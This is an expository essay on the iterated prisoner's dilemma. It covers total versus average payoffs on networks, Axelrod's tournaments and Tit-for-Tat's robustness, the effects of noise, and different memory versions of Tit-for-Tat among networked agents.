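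Over many random placements, each of the four fixed strategies gets the well-connected nodes equally often and so plays about the same number of games. Total payoff and average payoff per game then rank the strategies in the same order. In any single run, however, the strategy on the largest hub has an advantage under the standard payoffs.

A strategy's average payoff can be calculated per agent or per game, and the two can differ when its agents have different numbers of neighbours. Suppose one Defector has ten Defector neighbours and averages 1 point a game, while another has a single Cooperator neighbour and averages 5. The average per agent is 3, which weights both agents equally. Together they earned 15 points in 11 games, so the average per game is only 1.36, because the agent with more neighbours played ten of those games.

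The number of neighbours can also change during a run. In the base case of *Emergent Spatial Characteristics from Strategic Games Simulated on Random and Real Networks* (Zhao, Gan and Zhao, 2020), Cooperators and Defectors never change type, but an edge can break if there is a Defector at either end. Payoffs are totals over all current neighbours, so Defectors can end up with nothing per round because they have no neighbours left to play, however much they earned in each earlier game.

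### Research on totals and averages

Most published work on this choice concerns Cooperators and Defectors that copy more successful neighbours. We can't use it to rank the four fixed strategies, but it measures how much the choice can matter.

Santos and Pacheco started the debate in 2005. They found that when agents were scored by total payoff, far more ended up cooperating on scale-free networks, in which most nodes have few neighbours and a handful have very many, than on regular lattices. Szabó and Fáth attribute this to the connected hubs and report that later simulations largely removed the effect by dividing each agent's payoff by its number of neighbours.

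Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, repeated the simulation with total payoffs and with average payoffs, using 10,000 agents with an average of four neighbours. They reproduced the high level of cooperation with totals, but with averages it was much lower, about the same as on regular and random networks. They also divided the total by the degree raised to a power between 0 and 1, and cooperation fell steadily as the power rose from 0, which gives the total, to 1, which gives the average.

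*Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007) tested weighted mixtures of total and average payoffs, with R = 1, P = S = 0 and a temptation between 1 and 2. Cooperators dominated over the whole range when payoffs were totals, but almost disappeared above a temptation of 1.2 when payoffs were pure averages. As long as totals had even a small weight, cooperators still held most of the hubs, but they lost them more often than with pure totals and so could not spread cooperation from there. Strategies generally spread from well-connected agents to less connected ones, and this direction reversed only with pure averages.

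Maciejewski and colleagues derive the result exactly for a star. In their version of the dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a benefit, and payoffs only weakly influence who copies whom. With total payoffs, evolution in a very large star favours cooperation if the benefit is more than three times the cost, but with average payoffs no benefit is large enough.

Adding or subtracting a constant from every payoff can harm cooperation as much as averaging does. When Tomassini and colleagues used total payoffs, subtracting 1 from every payoff reduced cooperation. Adding 5 made the results erratic, with some runs ending in high cooperation and others in mass defection. Luthi and colleagues found that such shifts did not affect the outcome when they used average payoffs.

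Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, interprets the subtraction as the cost of taking part in a game. Masuda's networks had 5,000 agents with eight neighbours on average, and payoffs of R = 1 and P = S = 0 before the cost. When the cost was below about 0.24 per game, agents with more neighbours earned more, and scale-free networks supported cooperation as in the earlier studies. Above that, agents with more neighbours earned less, and others copied the less connected agents. Scale-free networks still had more cooperators than regular ones at a cost of 0.3, for temptations up to 1.4, but not at a cost of 1. From a cost of about 2, poorly connected agents kept their initial strategies for so long that the share of cooperators had barely changed after 5,000 generations. The cost made no difference on regular networks.

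This makes the original result look fragile. A cost of 0.24 is small compared with a reward of 1, and the cost of maintaining many real relationships is probably at least that high. The effect of the network depended on the early models' assumption, made without much discussion, that playing another game almost never hurts.

The gap between the two measures also depends on how the simulation starts. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) began with only defectors and let cooperators appear through occasional random changes of strategy. Totals again produced more cooperation than averages. But as the average number of neighbours rose from 4 to 16, cooperation fell under totals and rose under averages, so the difference shrank. Most of these studies set S equal to P, so a player facing a defector loses nothing by cooperating. When Ichinose and Sayama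 set S below P, as in the standard table, cooperation dropped sharply under both measures and survived only when the temptation was low.

Some results don't depend on whether payoffs are added or averaged. *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations* (2016) tested both measures in populations that play a mixture of two games, on square lattices, random networks and scale-free networks. The qualitative results were the same with both measures, though the numbers varied. In theory, the choice also matters little when all agents have the same number of neighbours. Maciejewski and colleagues show that in such networks, adding payoffs instead of averaging them only makes agents respond more strongly to payoff differences. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) finds no difference in these networks when payoffs have only a weak influence.

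Both measures are still in use. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses averages and calls them one of the two main conventions. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury, 2026) also uses averages, and shows that a network can still support cooperation under them. If some contacts can be more frequent than others and payoffs only weakly influence reproduction, any network of at least six nodes with a path that visits all of them has some set of contact frequencies that favours cooperation whenever its benefit exceeds its cost. However, if the benefit is only slightly larger than the cost, some contacts must be vastly more frequent than others. Averaging removes the advantage of playing more games, but which partners an agent meets most often still matters.

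## What the tournaments established about Tit-for-Tat

Tit-for-Tat won two round-robin tournaments, in which every program played every other program for the same number of games. No program could gain from a good position or from having more partners, so its score depended only on its own rule and the other programs' rules.

### Two wins

*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes a first tournament with 14 entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Axelrod added Random as a fifteenth program. Each program played 200 games against every program, including a copy of itself, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance. With the standard payoffs, two programs that always cooperated would each get 600 points per match, and two that always defected would each get 200.

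Tit-for-Tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504.5 points per match. The runner-up averaged 500.4, and Random came last with 276.3. However, in the score table from Rapoport and colleagues, Tit-for-Tat's 441 points against Random, mentioned earlier, are the lowest of any of the 15 programs. A program called Downing scored 604 against Random by defecting almost all the time. Because only one opponent in 15 was Random, this difference lowered Tit-for-Tat's average by just 11 points. If every fourth opponent had been Random, it would have lowered the average by 41.

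Neither Cooperator nor Defector took part. Every partner would have scored at least 600 points against Cooperator and at most 200 against Defector, and no program in the table has partners' scores that fit either pattern.

Axelrod then published the results and invited new entries. He received 62 programs from six countries and again added Random. Rapoport resubmitted Tit-for-Tat. The rules allowed others to submit it too, but nobody did. The entrants didn't know how long a match would last. Axelrod had drawn five match lengths in advance and used the same five for every pair. They averaged 151 games, so two players that always cooperated would each average 453 points per match. Tit-for-Tat won with an average of 434.7 points, less than one point ahead of the runner-up. Random came 62nd out of 63.

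### The properties Axelrod credited

Axelrod attributes these wins to four properties. Tit-for-Tat is "nice", meaning it is never the first to defect. It is retaliatory because it answers a defection immediately, and forgiving because it punishes a defection only once and then cooperates again if its partner does. It is also clear, because other players can easily recognise the rule and see that they benefit from cooperating with it.

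The evidence for niceness is the strongest. In the first tournament, the eight nice programs took the first eight places and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. In the second, 14 of the top 15 programs were nice and 14 of the bottom 15 were not. Nice programs cooperated with each other throughout, and there were enough of them to raise each other's averages.

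The case for retaliation comes from comparing the two tournaments. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. The second tournament included programs designed to exploit lenient partners. One of them, Tester, defected in the first game and, if the partner didn't retaliate, later defected in every second game. Tester never defected twice in a row, so Tit for Two Tats never retaliated.

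Tit-for-Tat's match with Downing shows how forgiveness and clarity can raise a program's score. Downing estimated how often its partner cooperated after Downing had cooperated and after it had defected, and chose the move with the better long-term prospects. It initially assumed that every partner was unresponsive, so it defected in the first two games. Tit-for-Tat punished those defections but rewarded cooperation, and Downing's estimates soon favoured cooperating. Both programs ended with 597 points. A program called Friedman, which played the Unforgiving strategy described earlier, scored only 207 against Downing.

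Axelrod called Downing and a program by James Graaskamp "kingmakers" because they did poorly themselves but largely decided the order of the nice programs. Without everyone's matches against these two, Tit-for-Tat's average score falls to 490 and it drops from first place to eighth, last among the nice programs.

None of the four strategies on a network learns about its partner as Downing did, so Tit-for-Tat's clarity has no effect on them. Retaliation limits what Tit-for-Tat loses to a Defector but can't make the Defector cooperate. Forgiveness lowers its score against Random, where it earns 2.25 points a game in the long run and a strategy that never forgave would earn nearly 3.

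### Running the second tournament again

Some of the programs choose moves at random, so another run of the same tournament could have had a different winner. Knight and colleagues measured how likely that was by running 25,000 tournaments with the surviving Fortran programs. They used Axelrod's match lengths and inferred one that the original report had left out.

Tit-for-Tat won about 63% of the runs. k42r, a program by Otto Borufsen that had come third in the original tournament, won another 31%. It plays much like Tit-for-Tat, but it can also break out of mutual defection and alternating defections. Every 25 games, it checks how cooperative its partner has been and switches to defection if the partner seems random or very uncooperative. The two programs averaged 2.88 and 2.86 points per game.

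Most other programs finished within three places of their original rank. The main exception near the top was Champion, which fell from second to 12th. Knight and colleagues found a bug in Champion's code that could carry a count of the partner's cooperative moves into the next match. They ran a corrected version but could not tell whether the bug had affected the original result.

Tit-for-Tat was the most likely winner in this field, but its win was far from certain. The field was very cooperative, with programs cooperating in 75% of their moves on average. The first tournament's results were already public, and many entrants had designed programs that resembled Tit-for-Tat or worked well with it.

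### Changing the field

Axelrod tested whether Tit-for-Tat's second win depended on the exact mix of entries. A program's scores against just five of the entries predicted its overall average very well, so he treated each of the five as representing a larger group. He then recalculated the results as if each group in turn had been five times as large, and once more with the part of the scores that the five did not explain made five times as large. Tit-for-Tat won five of these six hypothetical tournaments and came second in the other, behind a program that had placed 49th in the actual tournament.

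Axelrod also simulated a series of later tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. Tit-for-Tat stayed in the lead for 1,000 rounds. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top 15 that was not nice, increased its share for about 200 rounds and then died out along with the weaker programs it had been exploiting.

Both tests changed only the proportions of the original entries. Knight and colleagues added new entries from 209 strategies in the Axelrod-Python library. They ran a tournament for every possible set of one to four additions, almost 79 million in total.

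| Strategies added | Won by Tit-for-Tat | Won by k42r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

The table shows that a few newcomers rarely displace Tit-for-Tat while the original entries make up most of the field. The 85% doesn't mean that the newcomers helped Tit-for-Tat, because these tournaments used scores from 250 repetitions of each match length, so luck played a smaller part than in the 25,000 single runs.

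The result was very different when all 209 joined at once, for a total of 272 strategies. Researchers had used computers to train 11 of the top 16, including the top two. These strategies cooperated with each other but seemed to exploit weaker opponents. The best original entry, k42r, came 16th, so Tit-for-Tat finished lower. An earlier tournament in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) had 176 strategies, and Tit-for-Tat didn't win any of its 50,000 repetitions.

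### How a network's field differs

Tit-for-Tat won tournaments that had many reciprocators, strategies that return cooperation for cooperation. In the first tournament, eight of its 15 opponents, counting its own copy, were never the first to defect, and it scored at least 595 of a possible 600 points against each of them. A network with equal shares of Cooperators, Defectors, Tit-for-Tat agents and Random agents has far fewer reciprocators. If every agent met every other, they would cooperate in about 53% of their moves, compared with 75% in the second tournament.

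Cooperators also return cooperation, but Defector gains more from them than Tit-for-Tat does. As calculated earlier, Tit-for-Tat outscores Defector in a given neighbourhood only if f > c + 0.375q. In an equal mix, f is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.34, so Defector scores higher. If the other three strategies share the remaining places equally, Tit-for-Tat agents must make up more than 31% of the neighbours for Tit-for-Tat to outscore Defector.

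Tit-for-Tat's second place in the equal mix doesn't contradict the tournament results. It had fewer partners with which to build up cooperation than in the tournaments, and more that either couldn't be induced to cooperate or could be exploited by another strategy.

### What mistakes do to Tit-for-Tat

So far, every move has come out as intended. With noise, a player occasionally makes the opposite move by mistake, or its partner misreads the move.

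Suppose two Tit-for-Tat agents are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next game, its partner copies the defection, while the agent that made the mistake copies its partner's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, each earning an average of 2.5 points a game, until a second mistake. If the agent whose turn it is to defect cooperates instead, both return to cooperation. If the other agent defects, both keep defecting and earn 1 point a game until another mistake starts the alternation again.

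Each pattern lasts equally long on average, and every second pattern is an alternation. In the long run, the pair therefore spends half its games alternating, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff per game is 2.5/2 + 3/4 + 1/4 = 2.25, the same as two Random agents get from each other.

Rarer mistakes only delay this decline. If each move goes wrong with probability ε, the expected payoff in game t is

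2.25 + (1 − 2ε)^t − 0.25(1 − 2ε)^(2t).

The averages for two Tit-for-Tat agents with a 1% error rate are:

| Games in the match | Average payoff per game |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 |
| 50 | 2.77 |
| 200 | 2.46 |
| No limit | 2.25 |

The other pairings hardly change when mistakes are rare. A Cooperator doesn't retaliate, so a mistake between a Cooperator and a Tit-for-Tat agent has no effect after the next game. Tit-for-Tat's long-run average on a network therefore becomes 3c + d + 2.25f + 2.25q, while Defector's stays at 5c + d + f + 3q. Tit-for-Tat now does better only when

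f > 1.6c + 0.6q.

In the earlier example with eight neighbours (three Tit-for-Tat agents, two Cooperators, two Random agents and one Defector), Tit-for-Tat was slightly ahead of Defector. With rare mistakes, it falls behind, averaging 2.28 to Defector's 2.50. In the equal mix, Tit-for-Tat drops to 2.13, behind both Defector and Random. If the other three strategies are equally common, Tit-for-Tat now beats Defector only when more than 42% of the neighbours are Tit-for-Tat agents.

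Noise also means that Tit-for-Tat no longer always does at least as well as Cooperator on the same node. Between two Tit-for-Tat neighbours, a Cooperator still averages about 3 points, but a Tit-for-Tat agent averages 2.25. Cooperator does better when f > 1.33d + q, so unconditional cooperation is the better choice among reciprocators that sometimes make mistakes.

### Noise in the tournaments

Two tournaments with noise had different results. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread its partner's move, and Tit-for-Tat still came first. Misreadings often led it into alternating defections, but another misreading could end them. Many of the other programs were less forgiving and recovered less easily.

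Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1% chance that a move would be reversed. Cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves, and several programs from the middle of the original ranking rose to the top. Tit-for-Tat finished below k42r, which came 10th. The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves and Tit-for-Tat in 70%. Knight and colleagues add that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original entrants, who might have written their programs to handle errors if the rules had mentioned them.

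The two experiments used different kinds of error, but the field of competing programs probably had more effect on Tit-for-Tat's rank. Noise lowers Tit-for-Tat's score in both cases, so its rank depends on how much the other programs lose. The first field had many unforgiving programs that lost a lot, while the second had programs such as k42r that could recover. On a network with the four fixed strategies, Tit-for-Tat is the only one that loses much, because Cooperator, Defector and Random don't react to mistakes.

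Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three remedies for noise. Generous Tit-for-Tat lets some defections go unpunished, contrite Tit-for-Tat accepts punishment for its own mistakes, and Pavlov, which replaces Tit-for-Tat, changes its move after a low payoff. They found the generous version highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and the contrite version better when the other players had. The four-strategy set includes none of these, so its results under noise apply to strict Tit-for-Tat and not to reciprocity in general.

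### Objections to generalising from tournaments

Rapoport and colleagues argue that Tit-for-Tat's success depended on the tournament's format, its measure of success and its payoffs. To test the effect of the format, they took the scores from the first tournament, divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, Tit-for-Tat reached the final in 42% of cases, more often than any other program, but won only 11% of the tournaments. The original runner-up, by Nicholas Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, won 30%. Tit-for-Tat did badly in the finals because it mostly met other nice programs there and had no kingmakers to give it an advantage.

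The best reply is that nice programs won 99.7% of these tournaments in the same calculation. Being nice remained an advantage when the format changed, even though Tit-for-Tat lost its lead.

Their objection to the measure of success is weaker. Tit-for-Tat comes last if we count matches won, but the aim was to get the highest average score, as Arnold (2013) points out in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*. If the aim were to beat opponents, Defector would be the best strategy.

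There is no comparable answer on payoffs. Arnold simulated a population of seven strategies, including the four discussed here, in which successful strategies became more common. With the standard payoffs, Tit-for-Tat led after 50 generations, but when Arnold raised the reward R from 3 to 3.5, Cooperator led instead. In an equal mix of the four fixed strategies, however, the same change lifts Tit-for-Tat to 2.59, past Defector, which stays at 2.50. In another of Arnold's simulations, with ten strategies, adding a single version of Downing made Defector the winner instead of Tit-for-Tat.

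Arnold concludes from this fragility that such simulations can show that reciprocity may produce cooperation under certain assumptions, but not that it does so in nature or society. To apply them, a researcher would need to measure payoffs precisely enough to tell 3 from 3.5, which is rarely possible. Arnold's main example is Manfred Milinski's 1987 study, which interpreted the behaviour of sticklebacks approaching a predator as Tit-for-Tat. Ten years later, Milinski and a colleague concluded that they could not tell from the data whether the fish were cooperating at all.

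Arnold accepts that proving something possible can be valuable if the proof reveals something surprising, but denies that Axelrod's did. Game theorists had known since the 1950s that cooperation can be stable in repeated games. But that result doesn't show which rule will score best against programs that people actually write, and the entrants clearly didn't know, since most of them tried to improve on Tit-for-Tat and failed. The objection also has little force when a simulation or calculation is used only to find how four given rules perform with given payoffs on a given network. It applies once someone uses the results to explain how real people or animals behave.

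### Four claims about robustness

Grim and colleagues complain that talk of "robustness" is usually vague, and they propose a separate measure for robustness to changes in payoffs. For Tit-for-Tat, the word also covers at least four other claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Tit-for-Tat wins round-robin tournaments among programs that people submit. It won both of Axelrod's, and it is the likeliest winner when the second is repeated.
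- It wins whichever other strategies take part. This holds for moderate changes to Axelrod's second field, but not for the much larger fields of 176 and 272 strategies.
- It keeps its rank when players make mistakes. It did so in the first tournament's field but not in the second's.
- It resists invasion, meaning that a single newcomer with another strategy can't outscore a population of Tit-for-Tat agents. Axelrod proved this for partners who are likely enough to meet again, but the proof assumes that everyone else already plays Tit-for-Tat.

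## What Tit-for-Tat remembers when it has many neighbours

Tit-for-Tat copies the other player's last move, which is unambiguous when only two agents play. On a network, a neighbour has usually played someone else since the two last met, so its last move against this agent may differ from its most recent move overall. In some models, an agent must make the same move against all its neighbours. The calculations so far assume that Tit-for-Tat keeps a separate record for each neighbour. Other versions of the rule can earn much less from the same neighbours.

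The table below gives three versions of Tit-for-Tat as algorithms for an agent i that meets its neighbour j. C stands for cooperation, and every stored move starts as C.

| Version | Stored | Move against j | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner memory | M(i, j), the last move of j against i, for each neighbour j | M(i, j) | M(i, j) becomes j's new move |
| Public memory | L(j), the last move of j against anyone, for each agent j | L(j) | L(i) and L(j) become the two new moves |
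| One move for all | The number of i's neighbours that cooperated last round, and a threshold | Cooperate with everyone if the number is high enough, otherwise defect against everyone | Count again after each round |

If 1,000 Tit-for-Tat agents have 20 neighbours each, partner memory stores 20,000 moves and public memory stores 1,000. But public memory requires agents to find out what their neighbours do to others. One-move play needs only a count and a threshold for each agent, and assumes an agent plays all its neighbours at the same time.

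### A separate record for each partner

Partner memory applies the tournament rule to each edge separately. *Spatial Evolution of Automata in the Prisoners’ Dilemma* (Kirchkamp, 1995) uses this kind of memory in a model of players on a grid. Each strategy is a small machine with at most two internal states, and a player runs a separate copy of its machine for each neighbour. In one example, three people live on three floors of a house. The two upper residents play the Unforgiving strategy, while the ground-floor resident alternates between cooperation and defection. From the third game on, the middle resident always defects against the ground floor but continues to cooperate with the top floor.

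Players in this model also copy successful strategies nearby. Kirchkamp found more cooperation with these machines than with only Cooperators and Defectors. A group of Cooperators loses points along its border with Defectors, whereas Tit-for-Tat players can cooperate within their group and defect against outsiders. When all neighbours played each other in every period, almost everyone ended up cooperating if R − P was more than two-thirds of T − P. The ratio is 0.5 under the standard payoffs and 0.6 under Kejriwal and Luo's, both below that threshold.

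Stored moves can lower payoffs when a player changes strategy. In Kirchkamp's model, a player that switches starts afresh with everyone, but its neighbours keep their memories. Suppose a Defector next to a Tit-for-Tat player switches to Tit-for-Tat. It opens by cooperating, while its neighbour defects in response to its last defection. The two then take turns defecting and average 2.5 points each per game, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

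### One public record for each agent

Kejriwal and Luo use public memory, so a Tit-for-Tat agent can be punished for retaliating. If it defects against a Defector, the next Tit-for-Tat agent it meets will copy that move and defect against it.

When two Tit-for-Tat agents meet, each plays the other's last move. That move becomes its own last move, so the two agents swap records. If one record was C and the other D, the first becomes D and the second becomes C. Games between Tit-for-Tat agents therefore never change the number of defections on record, but they can move a defection from one agent to another.

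The numbers of C and D records change only when a Tit-for-Tat agent plays one of the other strategies. Its record is C after a game with a Cooperator, D after a game with a Defector, and equally likely to be either after a game with Random.

In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, let p be the probability that a Tit-for-Tat agent cooperates. Its next move copies a Cooperator with probability c, a Random agent with probability q and another Tit-for-Tat agent with probability f. In the long run,

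p = c + q/2 + fp, so p = (c + q/2)/(1 − f).

The denominator is the share of agents that are not Tit-for-Tat, so Tit-for-Tat agents cooperate exactly as often as the other agents do on average, regardless of how many Tit-for-Tat agents there are. In an equal mix of the four strategies, p is 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. It approaches this value quickly. If all Tit-for-Tat agents start with the record C and the Defectors have already played, p is 0.63 after one game each and 0.53 after two.

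Two Tit-for-Tat agents with independent records average 1 + 3p − p² points per game under the standard payoffs. At p = 0.5 this is 2.25, compared with 3 under partner memory. None of the other pairings change in the long run, because a Cooperator's record is always C, a Defector's is always D, and Random's last move says nothing about its next one. In an equal mix, the averages are:

| Strategy | Standard payoffs, partner memory | Standard payoffs, public memory | Kejriwal and Luo's payoffs, partner memory | Kejriwal and Luo's payoffs, public memory |
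|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 2.50 | 2.50 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Random | 2.25 | 2.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 2.31 | 2.13 | −0.06 | −0.38 |
| Cooperator | 1.88 | 1.88 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Under the standard payoffs, public memory drops Tit-for-Tat below Random. Under Kejriwal and Luo's, it drops Tit-for-Tat from first place to third.

If the other three strategies are equally common, Tit-for-Tat now needs more than 42% of the population to outscore Defector, up from 31%. Rare mistakes under partner memory gave the same threshold, because they also reduce the payoff between two Tit-for-Tat agents to 2.25.

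Public memory does have one advantage, which is that a Defector can exploit only the first Tit-for-Tat neighbour it meets, and only if it hasn't played anyone else before. With partner memory, it can exploit each of them once. A Defector with 20 Tit-for-Tat neighbours therefore gains 80 extra points from its opening games under partner memory and at most 4 under public memory.

The choice between partner and public memory matters when pairs rarely meet again. In a large equal mix where each pair plays only once, Tit-for-Tat averages 1.88 with partner memory, the same as Cooperator, and about 2.13 with public memory. Public memory is still slightly ahead with two games per pair, but partner memory does better with three or more.

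### How far a defection travels

Because records move from agent to agent, a Tit-for-Tat agent's score now also depends on agents that aren't its neighbours. For example, suppose a ring of eight has one Cooperator and one Defector opposite each other, with three Tit-for-Tat agents between them on each side. Every agent plays its two neighbours equally often, and the games come in random order.

A Tit-for-Tat agent takes over the record of whichever neighbour it plays, so its long-run rate of cooperation is the average of its neighbours' rates. Going from the Cooperator to the Defector, let the three rates be x, y and z. Then

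x = (1 + y)/2, y = (x + z)/2, z = (y + 0)/2.

The solution is x = 3/4, y = 1/2 and z = 1/4. Cooperation falls by 1/4 at each step, even though all three agents follow the same rule.

A Tit-for-Tat agent gets its record from its last partner, which may have got it from an earlier partner, and so on back to an agent with another strategy. On the ring, this trail is a random walk, and an agent's rate of cooperation is the probability that the walk reaches the Cooperator before the Defector. The same calculation works on any connected network if each step is weighted by how often the agents play each other. A trail that ends at a Random agent counts half as much as one that ends at a Cooperator.

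The average payoffs on the ring under the standard payoffs are:

| Tit-for-Tat agent | Cooperation, public memory | Payoff, public memory | Payoff, partner memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the Cooperator | 3/4 | 3.08 | 3.00 |
| In the middle | 1/2 | 2.29 | 3.00 |
| Next to the Defector | 1/4 | 1.21 | 2.00 |

These figures account for the dependence between neighbouring records. For example, the first two agents both have the record C one-third of the time, slightly less than the 3/8 expected if their records were independent.

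The agent next to the Cooperator does slightly better with public memory than with partner memory. Because this agent usually has a good record, the middle agent cooperates with it three-quarters of the time, but it cooperates in return only half the time. It therefore averages 3.17 points in their games, while the middle agent averages 1.92. With partner memory, Tit-for-Tat could never get ahead of a partner like this. The six Tit-for-Tat agents together do worse with public memory, averaging 2.19 points instead of 2.67.

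Replacing the Cooperator with a seventh Tit-for-Tat agent has a much larger effect. Games among the Tit-for-Tat agents only move defections around, and games with the Defector can only add more, so eventually everyone defects. With eight games per round on randomly chosen edges, about a fifth of the Tit-for-Tat agents' records are still cooperative after ten rounds and fewer than 5% after twenty. The same happens on any finite connected network with one Defector and otherwise only Tit-for-Tat agents, although it can take much longer on a large one.

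With partner memory, the Defector affects only the games on its own two edges. Its two neighbours end up averaging 2 points a game, and the other five Tit-for-Tat agents continue to earn 3. With public memory, all seven Tit-for-Tat agents end up earning 1. The Defector earns 1 in the long run in both cases.

Public memory is less fragile without any Defector. If one agent in a population of only Tit-for-Tat agents defects by mistake, the defection passes from agent to agent forever but doesn't multiply.

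### Passing on what one received

Under another rule, an agent remembers the last move that anyone made against it and plays that move against its next partner. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson called this "upstream tit-for-tat", and other researchers call it upstream or generalised reciprocity. Each agent has to store only one move and doesn't need to know what happens in other agents' games. Laboratory experiments have found this kind of behaviour in people and rats.

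When two agents with this rule meet, they also swap records, so p has the same formula as with public memory, but their moves no longer depend on whom they are playing. In an equal mix, the rule amounts to cooperating at random half the time, so it earns Random's average of 2.25. This is more than public memory earns, because the agent defects in half its games with Cooperators. Defectors benefit even more, because these agents cooperate with them half the time. The Defectors' average rises from 2.50 to 3.00, while the Cooperators' average falls from 1.88 to 1.50.

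Boyd and Richerson studied the rule on a one-way ring, where each player can pay a cost to give a larger benefit to the next player. If one player never gives, the player after it receives nothing and stops giving, then the next one stops, and so on. In a ring of N players, the defector still receives N − 1 donations before the gap comes round to it. Let w be the probability that another step follows. Defecting doesn't pay if

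w^(N − 1) > cost/benefit.

When the benefit is twice the cost, two players need w above 0.5, or an expected length of two steps. Three players need an expected length of about 3.4 steps, eight need 10.6 and a hundred need 143. The two-player case is ordinary Tit-for-Tat, where a player punishes the defector directly.

Real social networks contain many triangles, so a donation might return sooner than it would on a large ring. Masuda (2011) tested this in *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity* by extending the model to general networks. In the extended model, players who receive less than usual give less to all their neighbours, in proportion to the strength of each link. They can't tell which neighbour withheld a donation, so they can't punish that neighbour alone.

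Masuda calculated how likely another step must be for nobody to gain by becoming a defector. Triangles lowered this threshold only a little, and larger networks needed a higher one even when triangles were common. Scale-free networks also did worse than networks where everyone has a similar number of neighbours. Their poorly connected players have the most reason to defect, because defecting stops only a small flow of donations and so loses them little later. In every case Masuda examined, once one player found defection worthwhile, others followed until everyone defected.

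### One move for all neighbours

In other models, an agent must make the same move against all its neighbours, as is usual in experiments with human players. Jung and Hoey (2017), in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this the "Broadcast model". They report that plain Tit-for-Tat is uninteresting in this setting because the whole network soon either cooperates or defects.

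"Copy the last move" is not a complete instruction here, because the neighbours may have made different moves. Duncan Watts's generalised Tit-for-Tat adds a threshold called "hardness". Jun and Sethi (2008), in *Reciprocity in evolving social networks*, use a version in which an agent with k neighbours, x of which cooperated in the last round, cooperates if

hardness < (x + 1)/(k + 2).

With one neighbour, any hardness from 1/3 up to 2/3 gives ordinary Tit-for-Tat. With more neighbours, the same hardness can produce very different behaviour. An agent with hardness 0.15 always cooperates if it has four neighbours or fewer, but if it has eight, it defects when none of them cooperated. An agent with very high hardness always defects, so the rule covers Cooperator and Defector as well as many kinds of conditional cooperation.

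On a ring, where k is 2, a Tit-for-Tat agent with a hardness from 1/4 up to 1/2 cooperates if at least one neighbour does. From 1/2 up to 3/4, it cooperates only if both do. Suppose seven Tit-for-Tat agents share a ring with one Defector, and everyone moves at the same time. If one cooperating neighbour is enough, the Defector's neighbours keep cooperating because each has another neighbour that cooperates. If both must cooperate, defection spreads one step in each direction per round, and everyone defects by the fifth round.

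The different versions of Tit-for-Tat lead to these long-run averages on a ring with one Defector:

| Version used by the other seven agents | Defector | Its two neighbours | The other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner memory | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Public memory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passing on the last move received | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One move, both neighbours must cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One move, one cooperating neighbour is enough | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |

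When each agent must play the same move against all its neighbours, no threshold on this ring both protects the Defector's neighbours and preserves cooperation elsewhere, because an agent can't punish the Defector without also defecting against its other neighbour.

Cooperation may do better in highly clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. Masuda and Aihara (2003), in *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks*, report Watts's finding that generalised Tit-for-Tat survives among defectors when clustering is high. Rewiring more edges at random breaks up the clusters, and beyond a critical point the strategy dies out. Jun and Sethi let hardness fall when nearby cooperators earn more than defectors and rise when they don't. They also found more cooperation in highly clustered networks, provided that agents had neither too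 few nor too many neighbours.

This is compatible with Masuda's finding that clustering hardly helps upstream reciprocity. In Jun and Sethi's model, a cluster of cooperators can grow because agents respond to how well their neighbours are doing. Masuda holds everyone else's strategy fixed and asks whether one player would gain by defecting.

People in one-move experiments behave less predictably than a fixed threshold would suggest. In the experiments that Jung and Hoey summarise, the largest group are "moody conditional cooperators", who are more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours cooperated in the last round, and also when they themselves did. Tit-for-Tat lacks the second tendency because it ignores its own last move.

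### Records and gossip among learning agents

All the rules so far are fixed in advance, but agents can also learn their rules. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) studied 32 agents that learned from their own payoffs. In the basic experiment, each agent saw only its current opponent's previous move, whoever that move was against. It could therefore learn one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the move, or do the opposite.

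Son and colleagues call the copying rule a "retaliator" and treat it as identical to Tit-for-Tat. An agent surrounded by retaliators does face the same incentives, since its next opponent will copy its last move. But unlike tournament Tit-for-Tat, a retaliator damages its own record when it punishes a defector.

On random networks with more than about a fifth of all possible edges, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Son and colleagues argue that an agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row, so it has less reason to cooperate with a retaliator. The swapping of defections could also have contributed, but they did not test this.

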